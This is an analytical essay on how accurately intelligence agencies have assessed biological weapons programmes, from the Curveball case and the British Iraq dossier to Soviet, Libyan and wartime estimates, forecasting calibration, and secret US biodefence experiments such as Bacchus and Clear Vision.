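FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* reports that Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, spotted the reference and asked in June 2006 what the contractors had done. Within weeks he believed he had the answer. Leitenberg's *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (2006) reports that graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had drawn three vehicles for the CIA. They had apparently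 worked from a list of equipment that CIA staff and the contractor thought such vehicles would need, rather than from a detailed description by Curveball. Leitenberg concluded that nobody seemed to have built a mock-up or produced any biological agent or harmless substitute.

McLaughlin had given a more careful version in 2005, saying that an independent laboratory had judged the processes Curveball described to be "workable engineering designs". Leitenberg thought that McLaughlin was referring to the same drawings, and attributed "it works" to loose talk among senior officials. The drawings went into the president's daily intelligence briefing and later into Powell's presentation.

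Leitenberg acknowledged that new information might prove him wrong, and he did not say in his account who told him about the drawings. He also mentioned a training vehicle that another contractor was building in Maryland, and could not rule out that CIA officials had been reassured by it. If he is right about the drawings, the CIA counted its own staff's idea of a mobile laboratory as independent support for Curveball's story. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a truck was possible, which nobody had seriously doubted.

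The memorandum seems to have reached only the CIA analyst and McLaughlin's office. Outsiders could not read the line until the commission published it in 2005, two years after the invasion. Leitenberg raised his questions the following year.

### The report that Jones's staff could not read

Britain's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The specialists best qualified to check its chemical and biological claims worked in Brian Jones's branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff. They thought Iraq probably had some chemical or biological weapons capability, but they objected to drafts that stated this more firmly. They had seen no strong evidence of current production or storage.

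The specialists' superiors told them that another report resolved their doubts but was too sensitive for them to see. In *There was a lack of substantive evidence*, Jones recalls that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) tightly restricted access to the report and promised to show it only to the two most senior members of the Defence Intelligence Staff. The deputy chief accepted the assurance and ruled that the specialists should raise no further objections. Evidence at a later inquiry indicated that he had never read the report.

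Jones found a colleague who had access to the compartment, explained his staff's reservations and asked whether the secret report answered them. The colleague said it did not. This limited check put nobody at risk, because Jones learned nothing about the report's contents or source. He then recorded his objections in a memorandum, partly to protect his staff from blame if nobody found weapons in Iraq. His deputy, a chemical weapons expert, wrote another. Neither memorandum received a direct reply.

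The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, found that Jones had been right to question the certainty of the dossier's language on chemical agents. It also found that he had been right to question the dossier's claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes of an order, since the intelligence behind that claim was vague.

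The committee had some sympathy for SIS and accepted that the source needed more protection than usual. He was new, and the service thought he might become very valuable. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a later public inquiry, Sir Richard Dearlove, who ran SIS, explained that the service wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed during a sensitive early period. The service's own technical experts had also taken a preliminary look and favoured issuing the report.

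The Butler Review still concluded that SIS and the Defence Intelligence Staff should have arranged for the specialists to see the report. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* reproduces the review's reasons. The restriction had led to a stronger judgement about Iraqi chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified, and had deprived SIS of expert help in assessing its new source. The members of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who approved British assessments, had no reason to suspect that the usual expert analysis had not taken place. The review had also seen no evidence of an "insuperable obstacle" to letting the specialists see the report. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, after the chain of people behind it had lost credibility.

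A committee of Parliament read the secret report and said it could "understand the basis" for the decision to rely on it. Jones pointed out that the committee's members were not intelligence analysts. His staff had the relevant expertise but could not see the report. The Butler Review recommended giving the Defence Intelligence Staff's civilian staff a confidential channel for dissent, which would have helped Jones register his objection but would not have let him see the report.

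Britain made a separate mistake about mobile laboratories. SIS had no direct access to the source of its main reports on them and received an inaccurate account of what he had said. According to the Butler Review, an accurate account would not have supported the judgement that Iraq had recently produced stocks of biological agent. A single interview with him might have removed the main evidence for that judgement, even if he had stuck to his story.

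### How much to blame on secrecy

The damage from secrecy is clearest in the British dossier. The specialists had already identified the weakness, but officials overruled them using a report the specialists were not allowed to read. If they had read it, they might still have been overruled, but they could have said what was wrong with it.

In the American case, restrictions on information kept other agencies from learning of the warnings and hid the NIE's dependence on Curveball from its readers. Wider access might have produced a formal dissent, but it would not necessarily have changed the majority's conclusion. The same NIE also assessed some aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying for rockets. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were meant for a nuclear programme, even though experts at the Department of Energy openly argued that they were not.

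Poor vetting was a separate failure. Source protection made Curveball hard to reach, but it did not require Defense HUMINT to distribute almost 100 of his reports without trying to check him. Instead of citing "multiple sensitive sources", the drafters could have written, without revealing his name or whereabouts, that nearly all the reporting came from one man whom no American intelligence officer had questioned about his claims.

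The commission put most of the blame on fixed assumptions. It thought analysts were reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, given the country's record of using chemical weapons and deceiving inspectors, but found that this suspicion had become so fixed that they accepted evidence they should have recognised as flawed. The behaviour of the CIA's own analysts, who had the warnings and the satellite images and still trusted Curveball, supports this explanation. Secrecy was still relevant, because the analysts least attached to the story were mostly in other agencies and did not have the warnings.

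The effect of policy pressure is harder to assess. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. Every analyst it interviewed on the point said it had not, and an internal CIA inquiry had reached a similar conclusion. The agencies began raising their estimates in 2000, before Bush took office, which gives this finding some support. But they made their firmest claims in 2002, when war was already in prospect.

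There are reasons to be cautious about the finding. The commission relied heavily on interviews, did not take testimony under oath, and had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Analysts may also not recognise unspoken pressure, or may not want to admit to it. The commission itself described a "climate" in which some analysts sensed that challenging the prevailing view would be unwelcome. Leitenberg thought it was still undetermined whether the CIA alone or Vice President Dick Cheney's office was responsible for what he called a deception.

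## How accurate secret estimates of biological weapons programmes have been

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's programme is the best-documented failure of a secret biological weapons estimate, but it is so well documented because it was so badly wrong. That makes it a poor guide to how accurate such estimates usually are. A fairer test would include every case in which outsiders later learned what a country or group had been doing. There are only a handful of these cases, and they came to light because of wars, defections and collapsing governments.

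### Scoring an old estimate

Anyone scoring an estimate must first identify exactly what the agency claimed. "Country X has biological weapons" combines the claims that X wants them, can make them, is working on them now, and has a stock of a certain size. An agency can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so each needs to be scored separately.

The next step is to establish how confident the analysts were. If they gave a probability, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if false, and lower scores are better. An agency that gave a 90% chance that a programme existed would score 0.9², or 0.81, if it did not exist. If the agency had said 60%, it would have scored 0.36. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

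Most old estimates use words instead of numbers, and some of the words are nearly impossible to score. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) criticised estimates of Libya's nuclear programme for giving the year in which Libya "could" complete a warhead, but not how likely it was to do so. If the year had passed without a warhead, the analysts could still have said they were right.

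Establishing what weapons a country actually had can take a lot of work. In Iraq it took the Iraq Survey Group, a team of about 1,600 people including support staff. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its later stages, describes the work in *Finding the Truth*. Before the war, American officials had listed more than 500 suspect sites, but looters reached many of them before the inspectors did. Iraqis who offered to reveal hidden weapons often turned out to be after a reward, and some of the most interesting documents were forgeries. Weapons scientists became reluctant to talk after American officials suggested in public that the scientists might face trial.

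Even this search had gaps. Duelfer, the special advisor to the director of central intelligence (DCI), acknowledged in the final report (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004) that Iraq had too many conventional munitions for the group to examine them all. The inspectors concentrated on the sites most likely to have held chemical weapons. Their conclusions are convincing because the evidence from sites, documents and interviews, including months of conversations with Saddam Hussein, was consistent.

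However carefully researchers score past estimates, they cannot account for programmes that nobody has found. If an agency reports that a country has no biological weapons programme, and no inspector or defector ever exposes the one it has, researchers will count the estimate as correct, if they consider it at all. An allegation is also hard to score when nobody finds the programme. It remains unconfirmed, and researchers can count it as an error only if someone has searched well enough to rule the programme out.

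Uneven exposure of errors can badly distort the record. Suppose agencies have made ten mistakes, five false alarms and five missed programmes. Because accusations attract scrutiny, outsiders expose four of the false alarms but only one of the missed programmes. A historian would count four overestimates and one underestimate and conclude that the agencies were alarmist, although they erred equally in both directions.

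The real sample has a different bias. Most cases are in it because a government lost a war, collapsed, gave up its weapons or had a senior scientist defect, so the sample leaves out stable governments that keep their secrets.

### Germany and Japan

In the Second World War the Allies overestimated Germany's biological weapons programme and underestimated Japan's. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, they feared that Germany had turned botulinum toxin into a weapon. Stephen Arnon and colleagues report in *Botulinum Toxin as a Biological Weapon* (2001) that more than a million doses of vaccine were made for the invading troops as a result. Germany had no such weapon. Its biological weapons research was small and mostly defensive, and Erhard Geissler, who studied the German records, found that Hitler had forbidden preparations for a biological attack.

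Meanwhile the Japanese army was running a large programme in occupied Manchuria under a military doctor, Shiro Ishii. His Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments, and from 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities. China told its allies about these attacks during the war, but American and British officials considered the evidence inconclusive.

After Japan surrendered, American investigators learned much more by questioning Ishii and his colleagues. The United States then protected the scientists from prosecution in return for their data, and kept the arrangement secret. When the Soviet Union tried some of the unit's members in 1949, many people in the West dismissed the trial as propaganda. The full story did not become widely known until the 1980s. For over thirty years, therefore, outside historians lacked the information that American officials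 could have used to check the wartime estimate.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly expanded its weapons programme. The United States formally accused it of breaking the treaty in a report to Congress in January 1984, according to the State Department (2025). Analysts had been suspicious for some years, partly because of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

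Western intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but they had not grasped the scale of the violation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but did much of the country's biological weapons research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. He estimated that the whole programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

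Like Curveball, Pasechnik was a single insider whose story changed what Western governments believed. But Pasechnik had actually held the job he described, British specialists could question him at length, and Alibek had worked at a different level of the same organisation. In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the programme had existed. This was particularly strong evidence because he had little reason to invent a treaty violation by the Soviet Union, the state Russia had succeeded.

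Western agencies underestimated the Soviet programme, but it is harder to say by how much. Specialists dispute parts of Alibek's account, including how far Soviet scientists got with genetically modified viruses, and the State Department reports that key military laboratories from the programme remain closed to outsiders.

### Iraq before 1991

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies believed that Iraq had biological weapons and estimated its stock at up to 1,000 litres of agent. Iraq later declared that it had produced 30,165 litres, about thirty times as much.

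The declaration took more than four years to obtain. Iraq told UN inspectors after the war that it had only done research, and did not admit to making biological agents until July 1995. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq acknowledged only after his defection that it had filled bombs and missile warheads.

The figure of 30,165 litres may be wrong despite its precision, because it came from a government that had spent years lying about the subject. UN inspectors could not verify it and suspected that the true total was higher. If they were right, the original estimate was even further off.

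### Libya and al-Qaeda

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes and admit inspectors. This gave the Silberman-Robb Commission another chance to compare estimates with findings. It considered the intelligence on Libya mostly a success, especially on purchases of nuclear equipment, but the judgement on biological weapons was an exception.

Most analysts had believed that Libya was doing at least small-scale research on biological weapons, and that it had revived the work around 2000. Inspectors found no evidence of a current programme. The suspect laboratories all had legitimate civilian uses, as most biological laboratories do. One Libyan official said that the government had planned a weapons programme but that Muammar Gaddafi had cancelled it before 1993 because he thought it too dangerous. Lower-ranking officials denied having worked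 on an offensive programme. The commission concluded that the estimate "remains unconfirmed".

In a later compliance report, the State Department praised Libya for deciding to abandon its biological weapons programmes along with the others, according to DefenceTalk's *State Department issues report card on weapons agreements*. Libya's promise had not mentioned biological weapons, but a reader could reasonably have taken the praise as confirmation that the biological programmes existed.

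Whether the chemical estimate was wrong depends on its wording. Analysts thought Libya had made at most about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, and Libya declared about 24. The commission counted this as an overestimate, but 24 tonnes is consistent with "at most 100". By contrast, the true amount of Iraq's biological agents was thirty times the pre-war upper limit. The government that replaced Gaddafi in 2011 reported a further small stock of chemical weapons that he had hidden, so Libya's declaration had been incomplete.

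The commission also explained why analysts overestimated Libya's capabilities. The agencies had collected far more intelligence about what Libya was buying than about what its scientists could do with it. Analysts then tended to assume that Libya could use the equipment it bought.

The new evidence on al-Qaeda came from the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. US agencies had judged beforehand that the group had little ability to kill large numbers of people with unconventional weapons, and the commission agreed. But captured documents, searches and interviews with detainees convinced the agencies that al-Qaeda's biological programme was "both more advanced and more sophisticated" than they had thought. In this case, the old estimate was checked largely against a newer estimate by the same agencies.

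| Case | What the agencies believed | What emerged later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Second World War | Germany might attack with botulinum toxin | Small, mostly defensive research | Overestimate |
| Japan, Second World War | Evidence of attacks on China was inconclusive | A large programme and repeated attacks | Underestimate |
| Soviet Union before 1989 | A secret programme in breach of the treaty | A much larger programme | Right about existence, too low on scale |
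| Iraq before 1991 | Up to 1,000 litres of agent | 30,165 litres declared | Right about existence, too low on scale |
| Al-Qaeda before late 2001 | Little ability to cause mass casualties | Little ability, but more advanced research than expected | Right about ability, too low on progress |
| Iraq in 2002 | Biological weapons and mobile laboratories, with high confidence | Weapons destroyed in 1991 and 1992, no evidence of mobile laboratories | Overestimate |
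| Libya before 2003 | At least small-scale research | No current programme found, incomplete testimony | Unresolved |

### Whether the errors lean one way

Excluding Libya, the table has four underestimates and two overestimates. This is not evidence of a general tendency, because six errors that were each equally likely to go in either direction would split at least this unevenly 69% of the time. The cases are also related, since two of them concern the same country and many of the same agencies.

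The table suggests that agencies are better at telling whether a programme exists than at judging its size. They knew about the Soviet programme and the first Iraqi one but badly misjudged the scale of both. Iraq in 2002 and Japan are the clearest exceptions.

Analysts may also have overestimated Iraq in 2002 because they had underestimated it before 1991 and overcorrected. *Case Study* provides some evidence for this, mainly from Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the war they discovered it had been much closer than almost anyone had expected. The commission found that this "humbling discovery" influenced their judgements for years afterwards.

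But the effect was slow. As late as 1997, a committee of American nuclear analysts wrote that there was no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. If the shock of 1991 had been enough to produce a false alarm, it would probably have come sooner. It seems more likely that the earlier mistake lowered the agencies' standard of evidence, and that they still needed something like Curveball's story to meet it.

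Analysts can also overcorrect when their earlier view was partly right. In the 1990s, American analysts thought Libya was too inept to build advanced weapons. New intelligence around 2000 changed their minds, and within two years they moved the earliest date for a Libyan nuclear weapon from 2015 to 2007. Inspections later showed that 2007 was unrealistic. The analysts were right to respond to the new intelligence, but they had mostly learned that Libya was buying more and still knew little about its engineers.

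### Lists of suspected states

Governments also publish lists of countries they suspect. These lists are too vague to score in the same way, but changes in them are informative. At a conference on the Biological Weapons Convention in November 2001, John Bolton named Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria and Sudan. Of these six, only North Korea and Iran appear in the biological section of the State Department's report to Congress (2023), which also lists Russia and China. The State Department's 2024 and 2025 reports list the same four countries.

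Iraq left the list after an invasion, and Libya after it admitted inspectors. Syria and Sudan left without any comparable search, so a reader cannot tell whether the original suspicion was mistaken, the country stopped its programme, or officials decided the evidence was too weak to publish.

A list can also change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* notes that the 2018 edition covered only Russia under the biological treaty, and that other countries appeared in 2019. Yet the 2025 edition states that the report has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993. A classified version may have covered Iran in 2018. If so, Iran's absence from the public list that year is not evidence that the assessment had changed.

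The 2025 report defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep biological agents for use as weapons. This definition is hard to meet because it requires evidence of what the leaders have decided. The State Department applies it to two of the four countries.

| Country | Finding | Main evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Renovation of a military institute that once worked on viral weapons, closed military sites, incomplete declarations |
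| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Suitable laboratories and industry, its own reports of gene-editing ability, no declaration since 1990 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Public reports of relevant projects at military-linked universities, two incomplete declarations since 2011 |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s, and some current work raises concern | Two former production sites, military research on marine toxins |

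Most of this evidence concerns capability or secrecy, neither of which proves a weapons programme by itself, as with Cuba's vaccine laboratories. Russia's record makes the accusation more plausible, since the Soviet Union ran a huge illegal programme and Russia has never fully accounted for it. But Soviet actions in the 1980s do not establish what Russian leaders have approved since. The North Korean entry names no weapons site and describes no order from the leadership. According to the report, "additional information may be provided at a higher classification", so the evidence for both findings may be much stronger than it looks.

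The entry on Iran is more useful to a sceptical reader, who can at least see what would change the judgement. It says that the United States finds it difficult to separate some of Iran's permitted research from prohibited work, and that nobody knows whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to preserve a weapons option.

FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the report's 2020 edition for offering little evidence, though mainly about nuclear treaties. Other official statements are no more detailed. According to a Taiwanese news report (羅, 2026, *對日韓構成威脅！金正恩核彈「能打擊美國本土」 俄烏戰累積經驗*), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators in March 2026 that North Korea maintains biological and chemical weapons capabilities for use in a conflict or an unconventional attack.

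### How well analysts forecast in general

Seven cases are too few to measure anyone's calibration. Studies of ordinary intelligence forecasts have much larger samples, and the forecasts in them did better than the record on biological weapons might suggest.

In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined reports by a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes compared these probabilities with what happened for the 1,514 forecasts whose outcomes they could establish. The analysts were very good at telling which events would occur, and their forecasts accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

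The analysts were also well calibrated. When they erred, they were mostly too cautious. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on the questions that mattered most to policymakers, whereas the 2002 assessment of Iraq was overconfident. These results call for some caution because Barnes had managed the unit and because few agencies record numerical probabilities. Analysts who know that somebody may check their numbers may take more trouble over them.

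An American comparison tested whether access to secrets improves forecasts. From 2011 the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered questions about world events. The most successful team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Over the same period, US analysts with security clearances could bet on many of the same questions in a classified prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event is an estimate of the event's probability.

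Seth Goldstein and colleagues later compared the project's forecasts with the classified market's on about 140 shared questions. The project's best method of combining the volunteers' forecasts had a Brier score about a third lower than the market's. Journalists used similar figures to claim that talented amateurs had beaten professionals who could read secret intercepts.

That claim is too strong. When the volunteers used their own prediction market, they did only about as well as the analysts. Much of the difference may therefore have come from the method of combining forecasts. The classified market also seems to have had too few active traders. Access to secret information gave the analysts no obvious advantage, but we can infer little from this about questions that only a secret source could answer.

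### Why good averages may not carry over

Hidden weapons programmes make up a tiny share of what analysts write about, so an agency can be consistently wrong about them and still have an excellent average score. Suppose it makes 1,500 forecasts, and ten of them are confident false alarms about weapons, each with a Brier score of 0.81. If the other 1,490 average 0.05, the overall score is 0.055, which is too low to suggest a problem.

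Because secret programmes are rare, accusations are also less reliable than an agency's overall accuracy implies. If five countries out of 100 have secret programmes, and an agency correctly identifies 80% of them but wrongly accuses 10% of the rest, it is right about nearly 90 countries. But it accuses 13 or 14, and only four of those have a programme, so about 70% of its accusations are false. An agency that never accused anyone would be right about 95 countries but would miss all five programmes.

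The forecasting studies also could not include questions that nobody can resolve. Mandel and Barnes needed to know whether each event had happened, and the American tournament used questions with clear deadlines. Forecasters can be scored on whether a government falls by December, but usually not on whether it has a secret biological weapons programme. Governments also work hard to mislead analysts about such programmes, and one successful deception can affect every forecast that depends on it.

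Analysts become well calibrated partly by finding out when they were wrong. Election forecasters get an answer within months and can adjust. An analyst who misjudged the Soviet programme in 1975 had to wait until Pasechnik defected in 1989 to find out, and might have retired by then. An analyst who was wrong about Libya may never find out.

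## Secret biodefence experiments as evidence of a threat

An analyst who cannot see inside a foreign laboratory can sometimes build part of a suspected weapon to find out whether it works. American officials call this "science-based threat assessment". The work may involve testing a vaccine against an altered microbe, copying a foreign device or assembling a production line, often with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent. The method is appealing because an experiment gives a result within months, whereas it may take decades for a defector to confirm or refute an estimate of a hidden programme.

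In the late 1990s the United States began three secret biodefence projects. The public learned of them on 4 September 2001, when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) appeared in the New York Times.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The CIA began a project called Clear Vision in 1997. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb, and it asked its spies to find one. When they failed, the CIA built a model and tested how well it dispersed a harmless substitute for germs. The tests took place at Battelle, the research contractor that Leitenberg later linked to the drawings of Curveball's trucks. Intelligence officials stressed that the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working bomb.

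In the Bacchus project, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency set up a small germ factory in a disused recreation hall at the Nevada nuclear test site. An army spokeswoman told the reporter for AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) that the agency wanted to know how difficult and expensive such a plant would be to build, and whether it would give off "signatures" that someone outside could detect. The project cost about $1.6 million and ran two tests, in November 1999 and August 2000, using only harmless microbes. The team had no germ-warfare experts, only microbiologists and engineers of the kind that drug and pesticide companies employ.

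Jefferson was a broader Defense Intelligence Agency project. In early 2001 the agency planned to use it to reproduce an altered anthrax strain. Russian scientists had reported in 1997 that the strain overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether it would overcome the American vaccine too. Russia had promised a sample but never sent it. Some later accounts say the American copy had already been made, but in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held on the day the story appeared, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had yet produced it.

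Clarke defended the secrecy, arguing that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. She also said she did not think the details published so far had harmed the programme. The secrecy also applied within the American government. Officials told Miller and colleagues that President Clinton was never briefed on the projects and that the Pentagon did not tell the White House about the Nevada plant.

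Pentagon officials told the reporters that Bacchus had demonstrated how easily a terrorist or a hostile state could build a germ factory. But the spokeswoman could not tell AlterNet whether the tests had yielded any results, and she would not say whether the plant had given off any signatures. The public therefore had the Pentagon's conclusion but not the evidence for it, as with Ford's testimony on Cuba.

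### What a successful test can show

Bacchus showed that a competent team with a government budget could build a plant that worked with harmless microbes. It does not establish what a small group of terrorists could do, because the team had no need to hide from the police, obtain a dangerous strain or protect itself from infection. The army spokeswoman acknowledged that the work took some technical knowledge, and said that someone without a technical background, like her, would find it difficult.

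How much an analyst should learn from such a test depends on who carries it out. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that small groups could complete a certain task. She can test specialists, who would probably succeed whether or not small groups could, or novices, who would probably fail either way. The figures below are invented.

| Who attempts the task | Chance of success if small groups could do it | Chance of success if they could not | Her estimate after a success | Her estimate after a failure |
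|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Novices | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

A success by novices changes the analyst's estimate much more than a success by specialists, which she expected. Failure is more informative when it comes from specialists, because small groups would then probably fail too. If one group of novices fails, she learns mainly about that group, which may have lacked a skill that another group would have had, or may have given up because it had nothing at stake. A reader who hears only that "the test succeeded" cannot tell which row of the table applies.

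Clear Vision and Jefferson addressed narrower questions, which experiments are better at answering. A terrorist's skill does not affect whether a vaccine protects animals against a particular strain. But the CIA had never obtained the Soviet bomb, and the Pentagon did not have the Russian strain, so either copy might have differed from the original in some way that mattered. When a reporter at the briefing asked Clarke how anyone would know that the American strain was the same as the Russian one, she said the department would have to get back to him.

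Analysts can also be tempted to treat their own side's experimental success as evidence about the enemy. In *Biological Threat Assessment*, Tucker called this "mirror-imaging", the belief that an adversary would approach a technical problem as the analyst would. He thought it made laboratory studies of hypothetical future weapons a poor guide to which defences to build.

Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, found that American and British officials in the Second World War had little solid intelligence about enemy programmes, so they assumed that their enemies had probably already made any advance they were making themselves. Each success at home therefore made the enemy look more dangerous, although officials had learned nothing new about the enemy. One American estimate of January 1944 considered it "safe to assume" that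 Germany was much further ahead in experiments with anthrax, but Germany had no anthrax bombs.

### Skills that documents do not carry

Specialists also have tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and from one another rather than from documents. A baker who can feel when dough is ready, for example, may be unable to write down how. Much laboratory work depends on this kind of skill, partly because living organisms respond to small differences in handling. A threat assessment that counts only equipment and published instructions leaves out the tacit knowledge an attacker would need.

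Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, made this case in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). One of her examples is the artificial poliovirus that a New York State laboratory announced in 2002. Many commentators took it to mean that anyone with a published genetic sequence could now make a virus. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that part of the work depended on hands-on skill that the written method did not convey, and that even trained people could struggle with it. She argued that intelligence analysts pay too much attention to the spread of technology and too little to the people and workplaces that make it function.

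Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), extended the argument from individuals to organisations. She found that weapons programmes often fell short of their goals despite heavy spending, and that they advanced when specialists in different fields could share what they knew. Secrecy was an obstacle because a covert programme has to split up its staff and limit what they tell one another, which makes it harder for them to learn. One of her cases was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

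If she is right, Bacchus left out one of the main difficulties an attacker would face. Its team was hidden from the public, but its members could presumably talk freely to each other and ask for help.

The tacit knowledge critique has limits too. The Bacchus team had never made weapons, so its success suggests that ordinary industrial experience, which many thousands of people have, was enough for the stage it tested. Companies can also build skill into equipment or sell it as a service, so a barrier that stopped a group in the 1990s may be lower today. The known cases include few attempts that succeeded in secret, since those are the hardest to find. Tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt claims that a weapon would be easy to make, but an analyst still has to work out which skills a task needs and who has them.

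### The biodefence centre

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security made laboratory threat assessment a permanent activity. It founded a laboratory at Fort Detrick, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, and in December 2006 hired Battelle to run it. A 2004 presentation by the centre's deputy director described work on every stage of a biological attack, from obtaining an agent to dispersing it. Enemark observed in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the same description would fit an offensive programme equally well.

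Officials said the centre would be more restrained than the list implied. Gerald Parker, who ran the department's threat analysis programme, said the centre would not make microbes more dangerous merely to see what happened, but might have to test such a microbe if "validated information" indicated that somebody else had made one. This rule would tie the research to evidence about real adversaries, but outsiders could not see that evidence or judge how well anyone had validated it, and Curveball's reports had also been accepted as credible.

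By 2007 the centre was running 35 to 50 projects a year, mostly on familiar agents, to fill gaps in the department's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. A National Academies committee reviewed the assessment's methods. According to Okutani, who interviewed officials and a government consultant, the modellers took the sensible precaution of running the assessment both with and without intelligence about terrorists. The run without it assumed that terrorists could get every agent. Comparing the two runs would show how far the ranking depended on secret reports. But the department had not tested the model against past cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, which would have been a more direct check on its realism.

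The original plan was to classify all the centre's work, but according to Okutani most projects were unclassified. A project became secret if it drew on intelligence or revealed a serious weakness in the country's defences.

### Who checked compliance with the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention permits research for protection but leaves the limits of that research unclear. Its first article allows biological agents if a peaceful purpose justifies their type and quantity. A separate paragraph bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use, with no exception for peaceful purposes. Enemark argues that Clear Vision probably broke this ban, because "designed" refers to the object and not to its user's intentions. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. American officials replied that the model was incomplete and the purpose was defensive.

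Government lawyers had considered the question in secret. CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision, and after the White House learned of the project, one of its lawyers led a review by several departments that also found no violation. Officials debated the question again after the tests but did not reach agreement. A State Department official raised a serious objection, arguing that the treaty banned even a partial model, but the public and other treaty members did not hear it until the newspaper story. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members make to reassure one another.

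Tucker objected that each agency judged its own compliance. The Pentagon's review group, for instance, did not answer to the State Department, which takes the lead in interpreting arms control treaties. He wanted a board drawn from several agencies and annual closed hearings in Congress.

The Department of Homeland Security set up its own Compliance Review Group in 2005. Okutani describes how it worked:

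- The leader of each project wrote a summary and answered 22 questions about its purpose, agents and equipment.
- Intelligence analysts, economists and microbiologists sorted the projects by how much concern they might raise.
- The group's members, led by the department's deputy secretary, read a few paragraphs about the least worrying projects. They received a briefing on the others and had to sign for the most sensitive.

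By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so its senior members can have given most projects only brief attention. Okutani calls the staff who sorted the projects "totally independent" of the researchers. But the staff worked for the department's science directorate, which also ran the biodefence centre, so they had colleagues and a budget to protect.

Outsiders saw very little of this. In 2007 Battelle created a scientific advisory council to review all the centre's work, but did not announce its members. The council could raise concerns but had no authority to recommend changes. A presidential directive created another review group that year, with members from several agencies, but the government did not publish the document that set it up.

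Even a rigorous compliance review would not have answered the scientific question of whether a test's result supports the estimate that officials later base on it. Lawyers can establish that a test is defensive without considering that question.

### Steinbruner's proposal and the case for some secrecy

John Steinbruner, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, thought secret threat research was a more imminent danger than terrorism. He argued in *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research* that governments doing such work in secret make one another suspicious and may create the threats they imagine they are defeating. Each government can see that a rival is able to make weapons but cannot see its intentions, so it starts its own secret research, which alarms the rival. He proposed putting all threat assessment research under public health authorities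 and conducting it openly. His *In the name of defence* (2006) called the new biodefence centre, as then conceived, a threat to the openness that protects people from the misuse of biotechnology.

The reaction in 2001 gives this argument some support. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, quotes a European official as saying that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others" to pass off their work as legitimate defence. As the title suggests, however, governments said little in public, and the attacks of 11 September soon drew attention elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the three projects led another country to start or expand a weapons programme, though such a decision would be secret.

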